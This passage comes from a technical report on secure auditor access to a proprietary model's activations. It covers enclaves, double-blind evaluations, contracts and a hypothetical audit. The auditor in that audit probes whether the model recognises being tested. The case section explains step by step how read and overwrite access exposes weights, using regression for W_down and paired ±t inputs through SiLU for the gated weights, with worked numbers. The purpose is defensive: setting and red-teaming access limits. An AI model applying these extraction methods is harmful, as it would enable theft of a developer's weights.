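The 33% figure leaves out the larger cost to an auditor paying for computing time, which is capturing the activations. Capturing them made this model about 3.5 times slower even outside the enclave, and capture and the enclave together made it almost five times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that replaying the layers the auditor isn't reading could recover some of the lost speed, but nobody had built this at the time.

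The enclave does not protect data that its rules allow out. If the agreed program writes the input and output of every matrix to the auditor's file, attestation only confirms that it did so. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction. For models that need the strongest protection, it cites a requirement to audit the enclave's code to make sure it does not leak the weights. It lists defences against extracting the weights from a deployed model as a separate requirement, and it does not cover interpretability research.

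Enclaves also depend on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together to break the protection. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether such security assumptions are acceptable.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluations

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the audit institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google could not see the model's responses either.

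The published accounts of the pilot describe no use of activations. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the detailed report, says that AVERI staff judged the model's written answers to prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The pilot shows that two organisations can test a secret model with secret prompts, but it offers no evidence about limits on activation access.

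Its method for approving hidden code could still be useful. Each side may hide parts of its program if software checks that those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. Trask and colleagues could not apply this to everything, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than they would under the intended design.

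In activation audits, secrecy would also conflict with egress control. A developer who can't see the auditor's prompts or results can't tell if the auditor is collecting data for a regression. The program inside the enclave would therefore have to enforce the read points and limits itself, and both sides would have to approve it beforehand. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review already took more effort than the computing.

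*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what organisations use. For activation access, some of this infrastructure has been designed but not yet built.

### On-site work, contracts and disputed requests

When an audit needs the raw input and output vectors of a matrix, the developer can invite auditors to work in a secure room, where they can examine anything but take out only results that someone has checked. This prevents bulk export without restricting the analysis. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now.

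Travel and supervision make on-site audits slow and expensive, and the developer can watch the auditors' methods. The room also needs the same egress checks as a remote system, since someone could carry a regression's results out on a memory stick as easily as download them.

Contracts can cover what happens to data after it leaves the company. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where formal training, confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest hold auditors to account. They argue that AI companies' own staff may be riskier than auditors, because the companies often recruit each other's researchers. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely but possible, and suggest dividing duties between people and appointing a liaison.

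A contract deters people who fear being caught, but someone can run a regression on saved activations in private, months after the audit. The contract should therefore set a date for deleting the activations and ban combining them with other recordings. A contract does not help if a third party steals the data. Hurel and colleagues treat continued access as a separate risk and assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. The evaluator would delete the activations, and the developer would close the accounts.

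Casper and colleagues also propose a process for adjudicating a developer's objections to specific requests. They do not say who would decide or what evidence the developer would need. Without a standard of evidence, a developer could refuse almost any request as a theft risk, and the auditor could dismiss almost any refusal as obstruction. A reconstruction test on a public model would give the adjudicator evidence that both sides could check by repeating the test.

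### A request for one layer

In this hypothetical case, a developer has a secret model with the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 70B. It has 80 blocks, a residual stream of 8,192 entries and gated feed-forward layers with 28,672 neurons each. An auditor wants to train a probe to find out whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and asks for the residual stream after block 40 for every token in 3,000 conversations, about three million tokens in all.

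The reviewer first checks the read points. Reading one middle layer doesn't provide both the input and output of any weight matrix, so regression can't recover any weights. No other outsider has read vectors from this model, so the recording can't be combined with another. The developer confirms that it trained the model from scratch, which rules out using a public base model as a shortcut.

The reviewer then finds that three million vectors take up 49 GB, but the probe needs only one average vector per conversation, or 49 MB in total. The auditor agrees to take the averages, and the developer sets a lifetime limit of 100 MB, which leaves room to repeat the study once. If the auditor used the whole limit to work out individual token vectors from the averages, they would get about 6,100 vectors, all from the same layer.

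The reviewer approves the request without requiring rounding or noise, since neither would add much protection here. Access to the read point ends after 60 days, and the auditor must delete the vectors after a year.

### The request grows to every layer

The probe separates tests from ordinary conversations well. To find out where the model forms this distinction and whether it affects behaviour, the auditor requests additional access. They want to read the neuron values in all 80 blocks and the residual stream before and after every feed-forward layer, and to overwrite the residual stream at any of these points.

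Reading alone would now expose all the W_down matrices, which hold about 27% of the model's weights. This requires at least 28,672 tokens, and the same 3,000 conversations contain about 105 times as many.

Permission to overwrite the residual stream exposes the expanding matrices too. Reading the neuron values of a gated layer does not allow a regression for these matrices, but chosen inputs do. Suppose the auditor makes the layer's normalised input t in one position and zero everywhere else. A neuron whose two weights for that position are g and u then has the value

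f(t) = SiLU(tg) × tu

The auditor repeats the run with −t, as in Shi and Fu's attack. The two values sum to t²gu because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. Their difference is t²gu × tanh(tg/2) because SiLU(z) + SiLU(−z) = z × tanh(z/2). The auditor divides the difference by the sum to get tanh(tg/2), solves for g, and then uses the sum to find u.

For example, if t is 1 and the two neuron values are 1.462 and 0.538, their sum is 2 and their difference is 0.924. The difference divided by the sum is 0.462, which is tanh(0.5), so g is 1 and u is 2. If g is close to zero, both values are tiny and rounding makes u uncertain. In that case, the auditor can set two positions at once, using a second position whose weights are already known.

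Normalisation doesn't prevent this method from working, because it gives a vector and its negative the same known size. The method needs two inputs for each of the 8,192 positions, or 16,384 in all, and each input gives a reading from every neuron in the layer. Together with W_down, these readings expose all the feed-forward weights, about 80% of the model, in an export of roughly 113 GB.

A 1 GB limit would still leave room for two W_down matrices, so the reviewer refuses the request in this form and asks what each part is for. The auditor needs to compare layers to find where the distinction forms, and the developer can do this by training one probe per layer on its own server with the auditor's labels. The auditor needs to steer the model and read its replies to test the effect on behaviour, but doesn't need to read its activations.

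| | First request | Wider request | Counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Residual stream after block 40 | Neuron values and residual stream in all 80 blocks | Scores from 80 probes |
| Changing | Nothing | Any vector at any of the residual read points | Fixed steering along probe directions, with random directions for comparison |
| Data leaving the server | 49 GB, reduced to 49 MB | About 22 TB for the 3,000 conversations | About 0.5 MB of scores, plus written replies |
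| Weights exposed directly | None | About 80% of the model | None |

From the counter-offer, the auditor learns which layers carry the distinction and whether strengthening or weakening it changes the model's replies, but not which neurons are responsible. The auditor also has to trust the developer to train the probes correctly and apply the right vectors, although an enclave could verify the code. If the replies suggest that a few blocks need closer study, the auditor can examine their neurons on site and take away only results that have been checked.

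### Testing the limits on an open model

The reviewer's decisions so far rest on algebra and known attacks. Before the counter-offer takes effect, the developer can hire a separate team to try reconstructing a model through the same interface. Llama 3.1 70B is a good stand-in because it has the same dimensions as the secret model and anyone can check the result against its published weights. The team may know Llama's design but must not use its weights.

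The attackers start with a test that should succeed. They read the neuron values of one block and the residual stream before and after its feed-forward layer for 458,752 varied tokens, 16 times the minimum needed to recover W_down. This produces about 41 GB of data, and a single graphics processor can solve the regression in minutes. If the attackers can't recover W_down even with this access, their later failures would be weak evidence that the limits work. They also try the paired inputs t and −t on a few neurons. Recovering those neurons' weights is enough to confirm that the wider request was unsafe, without copying all 80 blocks.

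The attackers then work under the same limits the auditor will have. They may choose any prompts, open several accounts and use the full lifetime allowance, including the 100 MB of average vectors from the first request. They can't solve for a matrix directly, so their best chance is to train a copy on the model's written replies, with the vectors and probe scores as extra targets. A second team trains a copy of the same size on the same replies without the internal data. If the attackers' copy predicts new text no better than the second team's, the internal data has not measurably helped the attackers.

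The testers should score individual matrices as well as the whole copy. They should align the recovered neurons with the originals, then measure the error in each matrix and count how many recovered weights round to the original's stored values. The test text should be unlike the text used for the recordings. If the testers fine-tune the copy, they should also fine-tune the original on the same text, a step missing from the experiments on GPT-2.

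The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results and repeat the test with ten times the planned allowance. If the copies improve only at ten times the allowance, the planned allowance leaves some margin. If they already improve at the planned allowance, the developer can cut the number of scores or move more of the work on site.

The test can't rule out an attack nobody has thought of, and the secret model's activations may be more varied than Llama's. The developer can reduce the uncertainty about activations by running the regression on its own model and comparing the estimated weights with the true ones, although outsiders can't check that result. The team should repeat the tests when someone publishes a better attack and whenever another auditor gets a new read point on the same model.
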